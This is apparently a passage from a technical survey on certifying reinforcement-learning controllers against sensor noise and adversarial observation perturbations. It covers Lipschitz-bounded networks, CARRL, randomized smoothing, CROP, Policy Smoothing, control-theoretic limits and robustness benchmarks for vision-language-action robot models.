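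Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, use a network that can't exceed a Lipschitz constant of 1, whatever its trained parameters are. Each unit does the following:

1. It adds a trained offset to each input and takes the absolute value.
2. It sorts the results from largest to smallest.
3. It multiplies them by fixed positive weights that add up to less than 1, and sums them.

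If each input changes by at most ε, each absolute value in step 1 also changes by at most ε. The largest value, the second largest and so on then change by at most ε too, as does their weighted sum. Every layer, and therefore the whole network, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

A controller that picks from a list of actions cannot change its choice if the best score exceeds the next best by more than 2ε. A single run of the network gives that gap, so checking the certificate takes almost no extra time. Nie and colleagues train the network to copy an ordinary controller, the *teacher*, and add a loss that widens the gap wherever the network already agrees with the teacher.

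A controller that chooses an action by comparing scores can meet a slope limit of 1 by scaling all the scores down by the same factor, which leaves the choice unchanged. This doesn't work for a steering angle or a motor torque, because the size of the output matters. If the machine needs a gain of 2, the engineer has to scale the output up, which also increases the effect of noise.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka prefer penalties to special architectures because special architectures take longer to run, which can be a problem on a robot's small computer. Designs that compute the network's slope at every step do take longer, but the method of Wu and colleagues doesn't, because its rescaled weights are fixed after training and can be stored like any others.

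### Choosing the action with the best worst case

CARRL (Certified Adversarially-Robust Reinforcement Learning) changes how the controller uses the network without changing the network itself. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) applies it to a network that estimates each action's value, the total future reward expected after taking that action. An ordinary controller picks the action with the highest value at the observed reading. CARRL instead uses the linear relaxation method Fast-Lin to compute a lower bound on each action's value over all states within ε of the reading, then picks the action with the highest lower bound.

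Suppose a robot measures its distance to a pedestrian. At the measured distance, passing in front has a value of 10 and waiting a value of 8. For each metre that the pedestrian is closer, the value of passing falls by 6 and the value of waiting falls by 1. If the measurement may be off by 1 metre, the worst-case values are 4 for passing and 7 for waiting, so CARRL waits, while an ordinary controller would pass.

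A standard robustness check would only have shown that the decision to pass is sensitive to noise. In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) point out that this warning isn't enough for a robot, which still has to act, so CARRL gives it an action to take.

The first CARRL experiments included cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, with a reward of 1 for each step up to a maximum of 200.

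| Condition | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary controller, no noise | 199 |
| Ordinary controller, uniform noise up to 0.25 | 141 |
| CARRL, same noise | 180 |

CARRL recovered about two thirds of the lost reward, but Lütjens and colleagues set the defence's ε to 0.05, a fifth of the largest error. Cart-pole has four observed variables, and the chance that all four errors fall within 0.05 is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. The certificate therefore covered almost none of the steps, so the improvement is evidence that caution helped, but not that the certificate held.

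A larger ε would have covered more of the noise but might have made the controller too cautious. In a simulation with pedestrians, a robot with ε above about 0.1 metres moved away from the obstacle and never reached its goal. Lütjens and colleagues think this probably happened because the larger box contained states far from the training data, where the network's values were wrong. But they note that even with perfect values, a robot can freeze if every action might lead to a collision.

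CARRL guarantees only that the network's estimated value of the chosen action is at least the computed bound, provided the true state is within ε of the observed one. If the estimate is wrong, the actual reward can be much lower. The network also learned its values from noise-free observations, so its estimates don't account for sensor errors in later decisions.

CARRL also does not certify a small δ, so a slightly different reading of the same scene could still lead it to choose another action. It suits controllers with few actions and good value estimates. With 11 actions, it took about 20 milliseconds per decision, which would be too slow for the drone flight controller that runs 200 times a second, although Lütjens and colleagues say that evaluating the actions in parallel would save time.

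### Costs that come from the training method

Many of these methods reduce the reward when there is no noise. This loss might be unavoidable for any robust controller on that task, or it might be a weakness of the method. Comparing several methods on the same task can help show which. Nie and colleagues collected results for four Atari games, in which the controller sees the screen. All rows but the first come from methods designed for robustness.

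| Method | Freeway | RoadRunner | Pong | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (standard training) | 33.9 | 43,390 | 21.0 | 1,326 |
| RS-DQN | 32.9 | 12,107 | 19.7 | 239 |
| SA-DQN | 30.0 | 45,870 | 21.0 | 1,238 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 44,495 | 21.0 | 1,350 |
| SortRL-DQN (Nie and colleagues) | 33.9 | 43,697 | 21.0 | 1,324 |

These are average rewards without noise. RS-DQN lost more than 80 percent of the standard reward in BankHeist and more than 70 percent in RoadRunner. RADIAL-DQN and SortRL-DQN lost at most about 2 percent in any game, so losses as large as RS-DQN's are avoidable in these games.

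With noise of up to 1/255 per pixel, at least 99.7 percent of SortRL-DQN's actions in each game were certified not to change. In a RoadRunner test that searched for harmful noise of up to 5/255, SortRL-DQN still earned a reward of 40,905, while a controller with standard training earned nothing. The test doesn't guarantee that reward under all noise of that size.

Nie and colleagues did find a small loss in noise-free reward, compared with the teacher, on two simpler control tasks, MountainCar and LunarLander. Their training may make the network too smooth, or those tasks may need sharp reactions. Experiments alone can't settle which, because someone might always find a better method. Proving that a loss is unavoidable requires an argument that covers every possible controller.

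### The least sensitivity that an unstable plant allows

A linear controller can stabilize the lane-keeping plant x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u(t) only if its gain is more than 0.1. The same limit applies to the Lipschitz constant L of any neural network that computes its action from the current reading.

Two vehicles with the same controller and perfect sensors start a distance D apart. In one step, the plant alone would stretch the gap to 1.1D. The vehicles' actions differ by at most LD, so the new gap is at least (1.1 − L)D. If L is below 0.1, the gap grows at every step without limit, and at least one vehicle must leave the lane. Changing the training data, the loss or the network size cannot prevent this while L stays below 0.1.

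Setting the gain very close to the limit is also unwise. If the sensor has a constant error of ε, a vehicle with a stabilising gain k comes to rest where its correction balances the plant's drift, at a distance of kε/(k − 0.1) from the centre of the lane, and this distance grows without bound as k falls towards 0.1.

| Gain k | Change in the action | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.11ε | 11ε |
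| 0.2 | 0.2ε | 2ε |
| 0.5 | 0.5ε | 1.25ε |
| 1.1 | 1.1ε | 1.1ε |

The controller with the smallest δ is the worst at keeping the vehicle in its lane, because it barely reacts to either the sensor error or the vehicle's position. Minimising δ alone is therefore a poor goal, even among stable controllers.

The 1.1ε in the last row is the best that any controller can guarantee without a more accurate sensor. If two vehicles are 2ε apart, both sensors can report the point halfway between them, because the noise bound allows an error of ε. The controller gets the same reading in both cases and has to take the same action, so after one step the vehicles are 2.2ε apart, and at least one of them is 1.1ε or more from the centre. Remembering earlier readings doesn't help, because the vehicles may have been closer together before, with both sensors reporting the midpoint all along.

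Real robots probably have similar limits, but these are harder to calculate. He and Nakamura write that their Lipschitz bound of 2.0 was close to the minimum, and that lowering it further made the humanoid unstable. This fits the idea that balancing needs some sensitivity, but it doesn't prove that the robot itself sets the limit, because they found the value by experiment and with one training method. The value also depends on how they scale the inputs and outputs, so it isn't comparable with the vehicle's 0.1.

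### An optimal controller with almost no margin

Staying above the minimum gain doesn't make a loop robust. John Doyle's *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978) shows that these regulators have no guaranteed stability margins, so a controller can be optimal for its stated goal and still become unstable after a tiny change in the loop.

An LQG controller is the optimal controller for keeping average squared deviation and squared control effort low in a linear plant with Gaussian noise. It combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy readings, with a set of fixed gains that turn the estimate into an action. If the controller knows the state exactly, the optimal gains guarantee that the loop stays stable even if the actuator responds half as strongly as expected, or any number of times more strongly. Doyle showed that this guarantee no longer holds when the controller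 has to estimate the state.

His example has two state variables and one sensor:

- dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂
- dx₂/dt = x₂ + u
- y = x₁ + noise

Let q be the weight on deviations relative to effort, and σ the assumed strength of disturbances relative to sensor noise. The optimal design then has a controller gain f = 2 + √(4 + q) and a filter gain d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Suppose the actuator's response is m times what the design assumed. The loop can be stable only if

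- m < 1 + 1/(fd)

With q = σ = 60, both gains are 10, so a response 1 percent stronger than expected makes the loop unstable. Larger values of q and σ can make the margin arbitrarily small. A scale error in the sensor has the same effect as one in the actuator, so a sensor that reads 1 percent too high would also make the loop unstable.

Another controller could avoid this fragility with the same plant and sensor. It would estimate how fast the reading changes, using a filter with a time constant of 0.01, and push back with 10 times the reading plus 10 times the estimated rate. This loop has a larger margin, since it is stable for every m above about 0.2. But the controller is much more sensitive to noise from one moment to the next. A sudden sensor error of ε immediately changes its action by 1,010ε, while the LQG controller's action changes only gradually.

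Reinforcement learning often optimises an average of the same kind. With the same weights and noise, an algorithm that found the true optimum for Doyle's plant would produce the LQG controller, with its tiny margin. More training would not widen that margin. The engineer would have to change the goal, for example by varying the actuator's strength and the sensor's scale in the simulator so that fragile controllers get a low reward.

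### Limits that come from the sensor

In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-Based Control* (2020), Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti prove a related trade-off for controllers that estimate the state from camera images. The designer learns the perception model and its error statistics from limited data. The estimator that is most accurate for those statistics tends to do badly when the real statistics differ.

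Suppose an estimator averages a prediction with a camera measurement. The prediction's error has a variance of 1, the camera's error has a variance of 0.25 by day and 4 at night, and the two errors are independent.

| Weight on the camera | Mean squared error by day | Mean squared error at night |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (best by day) | 0.20 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.25 |

Giving the camera less weight makes the estimate worse by day and better at night. An estimator with one fixed weight can't avoid this trade-off, but one that detects darkness and changes the camera's weight can. The trade-off therefore comes from the designer's and the estimator's limited information about the conditions, and more information can reduce it.

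Some sensors make a plant hard to control no matter how well the designer knows their errors. Xu, Lee, Matni and Jayaraman (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, studied this using a stick balanced on a cart, with a camera tracking one point on the stick. They varied the point's height and the noise in its measured position.

Suppose the controller sets the cart's acceleration, and the stick's mass is at its tip. Let l be the stick's length, h the height of the tracked point above the cart and g the acceleration of gravity. Two rates matter:

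- p = √(g/l), the rate at which the stick falls if the cart doesn't move
- z = √(g/(l − h)), the rate of a growing motion that the camera can't see, because the cart's movement and the stick's tilt cancel at the tracked point

For any linear controller that keeps the stick upright, there is some frequency at which noise in the measured position moves the tracked point by at least (z + p)/(z − p) times the size of the noise.

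| Height of the tracked point | Least amplification of noise at the worst frequency |
|---|---|
| Tip of the stick | 1 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 3 |
| Halfway up | 5.8 |
| One tenth of the way up | 38 |

When the camera tracks a low point, z is close to p, so the motion of a falling stick barely changes the camera's reading. The controller then has to react strongly to very small changes in the reading, including those caused by noise. A neural network whose output varies smoothly near the upright position acts like a linear controller for small errors, so the same limit applies to it there.

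Xu and colleagues tested controllers trained by reinforcement learning and controllers designed with robust control methods from a learned model of the plant. For both kinds, the theoretical limits affected how well the controllers performed and how much data they needed. With a camera aimed near the cart, a better loss function or a smoother network could not bring the amplification below 38. Aiming the camera at the tip would lower that limit to 1.

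## Certificates from random sampling

Verifiers work poorly on networks of more than a few million neurons. *Randomized smoothing* avoids this problem by changing the controller. The new controller makes many copies of the sensor reading, adds random noise to each, runs the network on every copy and takes the most common action. The certificate depends only on how often that action comes up, so it works for a network of any size or structure, provided there is time to run the network often enough.

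### From a vote to a radius

For a reading y and a controller that picks from a list of actions, the procedure is:

1. Make many copies of y and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every component.
2. Run the network on each copy and find the most frequent action, A.
3. Repeat this with fresh copies and count how many lead to A.
4. From the count, compute p, a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy leads to A.

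If p is above one half, the smoothed choice cannot change as long as the error in y has a Euclidean length below

- R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) takes the formula from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's 2019 work on classifiers. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.128.

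The proof is based on the worst network that fits the count. The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on y, and an error of length r moves the whole cloud by r. A loses the most votes if the network chooses it only on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of movement. If A starts with a share p of the votes, this boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from y, and the move lowers the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, an error of 0.05 lowers the share from 0.9 to 0.78, and an error of 0.128 lowers it to one half, at which point another action could win.

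The guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, because p is estimated from a finite sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies lead to A, the lower bound on p at 99.9 percent confidence is 0.867, and the radius shrinks to 0.111. This confidence applies to each reading separately, so a drone controller that votes 200 times a second could issue a false certificate every five seconds on average.

Voting does not suit a continuous output such as a steering angle, but the controller can average the network's outputs instead. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) prove in *CROP* that averaging over Gaussian noise limits the Lipschitz constant of any action's estimated value to 0.8 times the range of values divided by σ. The proof requires only that the output be bounded, so it also applies to steering. Measuring the output from the middle of its range halves the constant. For angles between −30 and 30 degrees and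 σ = 0.1, the halved constant is about 240 degrees per unit of error. A noise bound ε of 0.01 then gives an output tolerance δ of about 2.4 degrees, plus an allowance for estimating the average from a sample.

### The certificate belongs to the smoothed controller

Engineers who certify the smoothed controller but install the original network have no guarantee for that network. Installing the smoothed controller can also have drawbacks, as Ahmed's experiments show. In these experiments, four simulated robots had to cross an 8-by-8 grid without blocking each other. They shared one network, and each robot saw only the 5-by-5 window around itself.

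| Training | Success without noise | Success in the worst of 21 noise settings | Average radius when smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adversarial | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adversarial, with a penalty on small radii | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Adversarial, then a separate network trained for a large radius | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The success rates are for the unsmoothed networks. Smoothing with σ = 0.10 cut each network's success rate without noise to about 65 percent. Ahmed therefore recommends using the unsmoothed network and treats the radius only as a sign of how smooth training has made that network.

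The radius can be misleading even as an indicator. The network with the largest radius was the worst at the task. It had learned from another controller's recorded runs, and in operation it reached states that those runs did not contain. Ahmed used 500 copies of each reading and 99.9 percent confidence, so the radius could not exceed 0.22 even when the vote was unanimous.

The radii are also small compared with the noise in the tests. Each robot's window has 75 input values, so an error of length 0.141 comes to 0.016 per value if it affects all of them equally. Some of the attacks changed values by 0.2 or more. The tests showed an improvement under those attacks, but the certificates don't cover it.

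### CROP's certificate for each step

CROP applies smoothing to networks that estimate the value of each action. It averages these values over the noisy copies and picks the action with the highest average. If q₁ is the highest average and q₂ the second highest, both rescaled so that possible values run from 0 to 1, the choice cannot change for errors shorter than

- r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

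With σ = 0.1, averages of 0.9 and 0.1 again give a radius of 0.128, but averages of 0.6 and 0.5 give only 0.013. Close values are common in control because the controller can often correct one slightly worse action at the next step, so this certificate can be weak when the choice of action hardly matters.

More noise makes the averages change more slowly with the reading, but it also brings them closer together, so the best σ depends on the task. Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods, mainly on two Atari games. In Freeway, noise up to σ = 1.0 still allowed good play, while in Pong the suitable range was about 0.01 to 0.03. The certified radii in Pong rose and fell periodically during play.

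### Following every run that noise could cause

If the noise bound ε is below the radius at every step of a run, noise cannot change any action, and the reward stays the same. This fails as soon as one step has a smaller radius. CROP's tree search can still give a guarantee in that case:

1. At each state, it lists the actions that an error within ε could cause.
2. It simulates each of them and repeats the process from the resulting states.
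3. It reports the lowest total reward among all the runs it has found.

This certificate holds even if the errors depend on everything that has happened so far. On Freeway, attacks often reduced the reward exactly to the certified minimum, so in those cases the bound could not have been higher. On Pong, the search certified a useful minimum only for small errors.

The number of runs can grow exponentially. If noise could cause either of two actions at 30 different steps, the search might have to follow about a billion runs. The search also needs a deterministic simulator that can return to earlier states, and its result applies to a single starting state. The confidence falls as the search grows, since every vote has to be right. With 99.9 percent confidence at each of 1,000 states, the confidence in the final result is about 37 percent.

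### Certifying the reward from noisy runs

Sampling whole runs avoids the search. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add one fresh sample of Gaussian noise to each reading and let the network act on it, without a vote. They run the controller in this way many times and estimate p, the probability that a run reaches a chosen reward. If the sensor errors of the whole run, taken together, have a Euclidean length of at most B, the probability of reaching that reward is still at least

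- Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

This is the formula from the vote, applied to a whole run instead of a single reading, so individual actions can change. That is an advantage in a game like Pong, where the paddle's movements matter far more when the ball is close.

Suppose a controller succeeds in 99 percent of runs with σ = 0.5.

| Total error B | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.25 | 97% |
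| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |

Kumar and colleagues computed such guarantees from 10,000 simulated runs per task, at 95 percent confidence. In 200-step cart-pole and a version of Pong that ends after one point, the smoothed controllers were guaranteed more reward than unsmoothed controllers earned under an actual attack. The smoothed controllers earned much more under attack than they were guaranteed, but it is unclear whether the guarantees were unnecessarily low or the attack was too weak.

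The 10,000 runs would take about a week without a break on a real machine if each took a minute, so engineers will usually do them in a simulator. The resulting guarantee then applies to the simulated plant.

### Errors that depend on earlier noise

The standard smoothing proof assumes that the error is fixed before the noise is drawn. The error then shifts the centre of the bell curve that the noisy readings follow without changing its shape. In a feedback loop, later errors can depend on earlier noise. Suppose the noise makes the controller steer left at the first step. An adversary who sees the turn learns something about that noise and can use it to choose the second error. The pair of noisy readings then no longer follows a bell curve around a single shifted centre, so the proof fails.

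Ordinary sensor errors can cause the same problem without an adversary. The taxiing aircraft's camera gave especially poor position estimates near the runway's edge. If the controller adds noise to its readings, that noise affects whether the aircraft drifts towards the edge, and therefore how large the next sensor error is.

Kumar and colleagues therefore prove a new version of the result, in which each error may depend on all earlier states, readings, noise and actions:

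1. They show that an adversary gains nothing by choosing errors at random. Some outcome of the random choices does the most harm, and a fixed rule could always use that one.
2. They start at the last step and move the adversary's budget to earlier steps, one at a time. Because Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, the worst possible harm depends only on the total length of the errors and not on which readings contain them.
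3. At the end, the whole budget is in one component of the first reading. This is a single shifted bell curve, which gives the formula.

They also construct a one-step game in which the loss is as large as the formula allows, so any better guarantee needs some assumption about the plant or the controller.

CROP has a similar bound on reward for runs of H steps with an error of at most ε at each step. For example, with ε = 0.01, H = 200 and σ = 0.1, it guarantees that the median reward under attack is no lower than roughly the 8th percentile of the reward without attack. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their version cannot be used against an attacker who adapts. But their formula is the same as that of Kumar and colleagues with B = ε√H, so Kumar and colleagues' newer proof extends it to the adaptive case.

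### A budget for the whole run

The total error B is a *budget* that all the steps share, and the squared errors can sum to at most B². A budget of 0.5 over 200 steps allows an equal error of 0.5/√200, or about 0.035, at every step. It also allows a single error of 0.5, or errors of 0.05 at 100 of the steps, with none at the others. This is useful for brief faults, such as a reflection that distorts a few camera readings.

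It is less useful for noise that never stops. Suppose a controller has four sensor channels, each with random errors of standard deviation 0.02. Over 200 steps, these errors typically have a total length of 0.57, which already exceeds the budget. Random errors like these largely cancel, but they use up as much of the budget as errors of the same size chosen by an adversary.

Longer runs make this worse, because a run four times as long needs twice the budget if the error at each step stays the same size. Keeping the same guarantee then requires twice as much added noise, and eventually the controller can no longer do its job. Kumar and colleagues had this problem with full games of Pong (played to 21 goals), for which their guarantees were too weak to be useful. The formula allows for a plant in which one early error affects all later rewards, but in Pong each point depends only slightly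 on the one before.

### Rare bad runs

An average reward can hide occasional disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, published in September 2026, certify a measure that gives bad runs more weight:

- (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], with β < 0

R is the total reward of a run and E is the average over runs. For β close to zero, the measure is roughly the average reward minus |β|/2 times its variance. Suppose one controller earns a reward of 1 in 80 percent of runs and 0 in the rest, while another always earns 0.75. The first controller has the higher average reward, 0.80, but with β = −0.6 it scores 0.746 on the measure, below the second controller's 0.75.

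To compute the certificate, they limit how much the errors can change the probability distribution over runs, then find the worst distribution within that limit. This reduces to an optimisation problem with two variables. The derivation assumes that only the first reading contains an error, which would be a serious restriction for a sensor that is always noisy. For the kinds of budget they tested, the theorem by Kumar and colleagues should remove this restriction, because it shows that spreading the errors over later readings can do no more harm than confining them to the first.

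The experiments covered a simulated moon landing, cart-pole and a machine that wears out. Controllers trained to avoid risk generally had better guarantees than those trained for average reward, even when the guarantee was for average reward. Too much caution weakened the guarantees: in the moon landing, they improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7 but got worse at −0.8.

In the example of the wearing machine, this may be because a cautious controller orders repairs at a lower level of wear, so a misread level is less likely to change its decision. But an overly cautious controller orders repairs that the machine doesn't need, which adds to the cost.

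### Vision-language-action models

A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models typically have billions of parameters, so researchers usually judge their robustness by testing. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 40 simulated tasks, with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. The models succeeded in 79 to 97 percent of runs without disturbances, but in only 40 to 63 percent with them.

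The table shows how much of their undisturbed success rate the models kept under some of the disturbances.

| Disturbance | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the camera image covered | 33% | 23–44% |
| Noise in the measured position and angle of the robot's hand | 39% | 29–51% |
| Motion blur | 46% | 2–69% |
| Actions delayed by one to five steps | 48% | 42–59% |
| Irrelevant clauses added to the instruction | 49% | 0.4–72% |

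Success without disturbances predicted these results poorly. Two of the models each succeeded in 95 percent of undisturbed runs, but their overall success rates were 57 and 50 percent.

Some of the loss may come from the test itself. A model called CogACT kept 71 percent of its success when the robot's readings of its own joints and hand were missing, and this figure hardly changed whether a tenth of the readings were lost or all of them. If CogACT barely uses the readings, losing them can't explain a 29 percent drop in success.

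*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that noise in the actions did more harm than noise in the inputs, while Chen and colleagues found vision slightly more fragile than action. The studies used disturbances of different kinds and strengths, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Guo and colleagues also trained models on the most harmful action noise they could find and on varied inputs, which raised success under disturbance by 10 to 13 percentage points.

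These are all test results, and neither benchmark provides a certificate. The networks in CROP, Policy Smoothing and Ahmed's study are far smaller than the models tested on these benchmarks. Smoothing could in principle be applied to a large model. The number of runs would be manageable, since each Policy Smoothing guarantee required 10,000 and LIBERO-MOR used 13,400 per model.

The harder problem is how little added noise the models can take. LIBERO-MOR's camera noise had a standard deviation (σ) of 0.01 to 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and under it the success rate of one model, UniVLA, fell by more than a third. If a better model still succeeded in 90 percent of runs at σ = 0.05, Policy Smoothing could guarantee a success rate of at least 50 percent only for a total error of up to 0.064. Changing one colour value of one pixel in one frame by 16 of the usual 256 levels would nearly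 reach that limit, whereas even the mildest occlusion in LIBERO-MOR covers a tenth of the image.

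## Why small errors at each step can grow over time

A per-step certificate covers one action, but in a feedback loop, noise from earlier steps also affects each action. The lane-keeping vehicle is simple enough that we can trace these effects exactly.

With gain k, the vehicle's loop is x(t+1) = (1.1 − k) x(t) − k n(t). Let e(t) be the gap between this vehicle and an identical one that starts in the same place and has a perfect sensor. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

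- e(t+1) = (1.1 − k) e(t) − k n(t), with e(0) = 0

Write a for the size of 1.1 − k. Each step multiplies the old gap by a and adds at most kε, so the gap is at most

- kε after one step
- kε(1 + a) after two steps
- kε(1 + a + … + a^(t−1)) = kε(1 − a^t)/(1 − a) after t steps

If a is below 1, the gap never exceeds kε/(1 − a). If a is above 1, it can grow without limit.

| Gain k | Largest change in one action | Gap after 10 steps | Gap after 100 steps | Starting offset after 100 steps |
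|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6ε | 1.2ε | 1.2ε | practically gone |
| 0.15 | 0.15ε | 1.2ε | 3.0ε | 0.6% of its size |
| 0.05 | 0.05ε | 0.6ε | 130ε | about 130 times larger |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 13,800 times larger |

A gain of 0.15 makes each single action four times as robust as a gain of 0.6 does, but it lets the vehicle end up 2.5 times as far off course because weaker steering corrects old errors more slowly. A gain of 0.05 has an even better certificate and lets the vehicle drift off course without limit. With a gain of 0, the certificate is perfect, but a vehicle that starts 1 millimetre from the centre of its lane is 13.8 metres from it after 100 steps.

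A short test would miss the problem, because the gain of 0.05 allows a smaller gap than the gain of 0.6 for the first 16 steps.

Testing with random noise can be misleading too. For gains below 1.1, the worst noise is a constant error of ε, which pushes the vehicle the same way at every step. Independent errors, uniform between −ε and ε, partly cancel. In the long run, they typically produce a gap of 0.40ε for a gain of 0.6 and 0.28ε for a gain of 0.15, so a test with such noise would make the gain of 0.15 look better, although it does worse when the sensor is biased. Even with this cancellation, the typical gap for a gain of 0.05 is about 12ε after 100 steps.

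### What a nonlinear loop needs besides the certificate

A neural network's slope varies, so there is no single factor a to put into the sum. Using upper limits on the slopes instead gives a valid but nearly useless bound. In the example, the plant multiplies a gap by at most 1.1 and the controller's response is at most 0.6 times the gap, so one step multiplies the gap by at most 1.7. For a gain of 0.6, this limits the gap after 10 steps to 172ε, while the true limit is 1.2ε.

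Those limits alone cannot give a better bound. Suppose a sign error makes the controller steer away from the centre of the lane, with u = +0.6(x + n). Its Lipschitz constant is still 0.6 and its per-step certificate is still 0.6ε, but the loop multiplies every gap by 1.7 at each step, and the gap after 10 steps can reach 172ε. A better bound therefore requires information about how the controller and plant work together.

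Control theorists state this fact as *input-to-state stability*. If w is a disturbance that enters the loop, the loop has this property when

- ‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + κ(largest ‖w‖ so far)

Here β shrinks to zero over time, so the effect of the starting state fades. The term κ is zero without a disturbance and grows with the disturbance's size, so a small disturbance leaves the machine near its resting point.

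Input-to-state stability is not quite enough to compare a noisy run with a clean one. Suppose a loop moves from x to F(x) + w at each step, where F is zero for x from 0 to 1, rises with slope 2 until x is 4/3, and equals x/2 from there on, with the same shape mirrored for negative x. Since F(x) is never more than half the size of x, the loop is input-to-state stable. Yet under a constant push of w = 0.8, one vehicle can stay at 0.8 forever and another at 1.6. Both are as close to zero as the definition requires, but they remain 0.8 apart.

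The *incremental* form compares any two runs directly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use a strong version in which effects fade exponentially. For some C of at least 1 and some ρ between 0 and 1, any two runs x and x′ with added inputs d and d′ must satisfy

- ‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x(0) − x′(0)‖ + C Σ ρ^(t−1−j) ‖d(j) − d′(j)‖, summed over the steps j from 0 to t − 1

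With this, a per-step certificate becomes a bound on the whole run:

1. At each step, write the noisy action as π(x + n) = π(x) + d. The certificate guarantees that d is no larger than δ.
2. The noisy run is then a run of the noise-free loop with an added input of size at most δ.
3. Compare it with the clean run from the same starting state, for which the added input is zero. The gap is at most C(1 + ρ + ρ² + …)δ, which is at most Cδ/(1 − ρ).

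For the vehicle with a gain of 0.6, C is 1, ρ is 0.5 and δ is 0.6ε, which gives 1.2ε again.

The constant C is easy to overlook because it is 1 in the example. Suppose instead that a loop has two state variables, each of which halves at every step, and that the first also receives 10 times the value of the second. A constant error of δ added to the second variable at each step then holds that variable at 2δ and the first at 40δ, although neither variable looks sensitive to error on its own.

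The certificate also has to hold wherever the noisy run may go. If it covers all states within a distance r of the clean run, and Cδ/(1 − ρ) is at most r, the noisy run can't leave the covered region, because each step's bound keeps the next state inside it. A local certificate at a few recorded readings doesn't guarantee this. Finding C and ρ for a particular neural network and plant requires a separate proof, which is usually harder.

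### The bound on lost reward

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. In each state s, an adversary picks a false state ν(s) from a set B(s) of allowed false states. The controller draws its action from π(·|ν(s)), but the plant evolves from the true state s. The adversary follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state.

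For a fixed controller, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the adversary's actions are the false states it reports and its reward is the negative of the controller's. Finding the best controller is harder, and sometimes no controller is at least as good as all the others in every state. Zhang and colleagues show this with a three-state game in which the adversary can report any state as any other and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The best controller for true readings has a value of 100 from every state, but the adversary reduces this to 0. A controller that tosses a coin has a value of 50 with or without the adversary, since it ignores its readings. A third controller, which always takes the same action, has a value of 100 from two of the states and 0 from the other.

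Their Theorem 5 limits the damage for any given controller. Let τ be the largest total variation distance that an allowed error can cause between the controller's action distributions. Then

- lost value ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max τ

where R_max is the largest size of a reward in one step. At γ = 0.99, the factor in front of τ is 19,802 R_max.

This constant is slightly too small. The proof adapts an inequality from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which compares the values of two policies. One of its terms averages the reward lost in a single step over the states that the controller visits. A value adds up the rewards of all steps, so this average needs a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which the published proof leaves out. Putting it back gives

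- lost value ≤ 2 R_max τ/(1 − γ)²

A simple example shows that the correction is necessary. A robot earns 1 per step while it stands and −1 per step from the moment it falls, and it never gets up. With a perfect sensor it never falls, but noise gives it a 0.01 chance of taking the fatal action at each step. With γ = 0.5, the noise lowers its value by 0.079, which exceeds the published formula's bound of 0.06 but is within the corrected bound of 0.08.

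At γ = 0.99 the corrected factor is 20,000 R_max, only 1 percent larger than the published one, so the error hardly matters in practice. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) independently derives 2/(1 − γ)² for a related problem with rewards of at most 1. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) still uses the published constant.

The size of the factor is a bigger problem. At γ = 0.99, no controller can lose more than 200 R_max. This bound, like the earlier one for Lipschitz-limited behaviour cloning, is therefore informative only if τ is below 0.01. It guarantees a loss of at most a tenth of the possible range only if noise changes the action probabilities by no more than 0.001.

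For a controller that draws its steering angle from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, τ is about 0.4 times the number of degrees by which sensor noise shifts the centre of the curve. The bound guarantees nothing once that shift exceeds 0.025 degrees. For a controller without randomness, any change in the action makes τ equal to 1, so Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the actions to make the theorem applicable.

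The square in (1 − γ)² comes from two factors, each about 100 when γ = 0.99. Rewards count for about 100 steps, and noise can cause a wrong action at any of them. Each wrong action may then spoil the reward for the next 100 steps, as it does when the robot falls. In the lane-keeping loop with a gain of 0.6, however, the effect of a wrong action halves at every step, so most of the second factor of 100 is unnecessary. The theorem's bound still includes all of it because the theorem uses no information about how the plant recovers.

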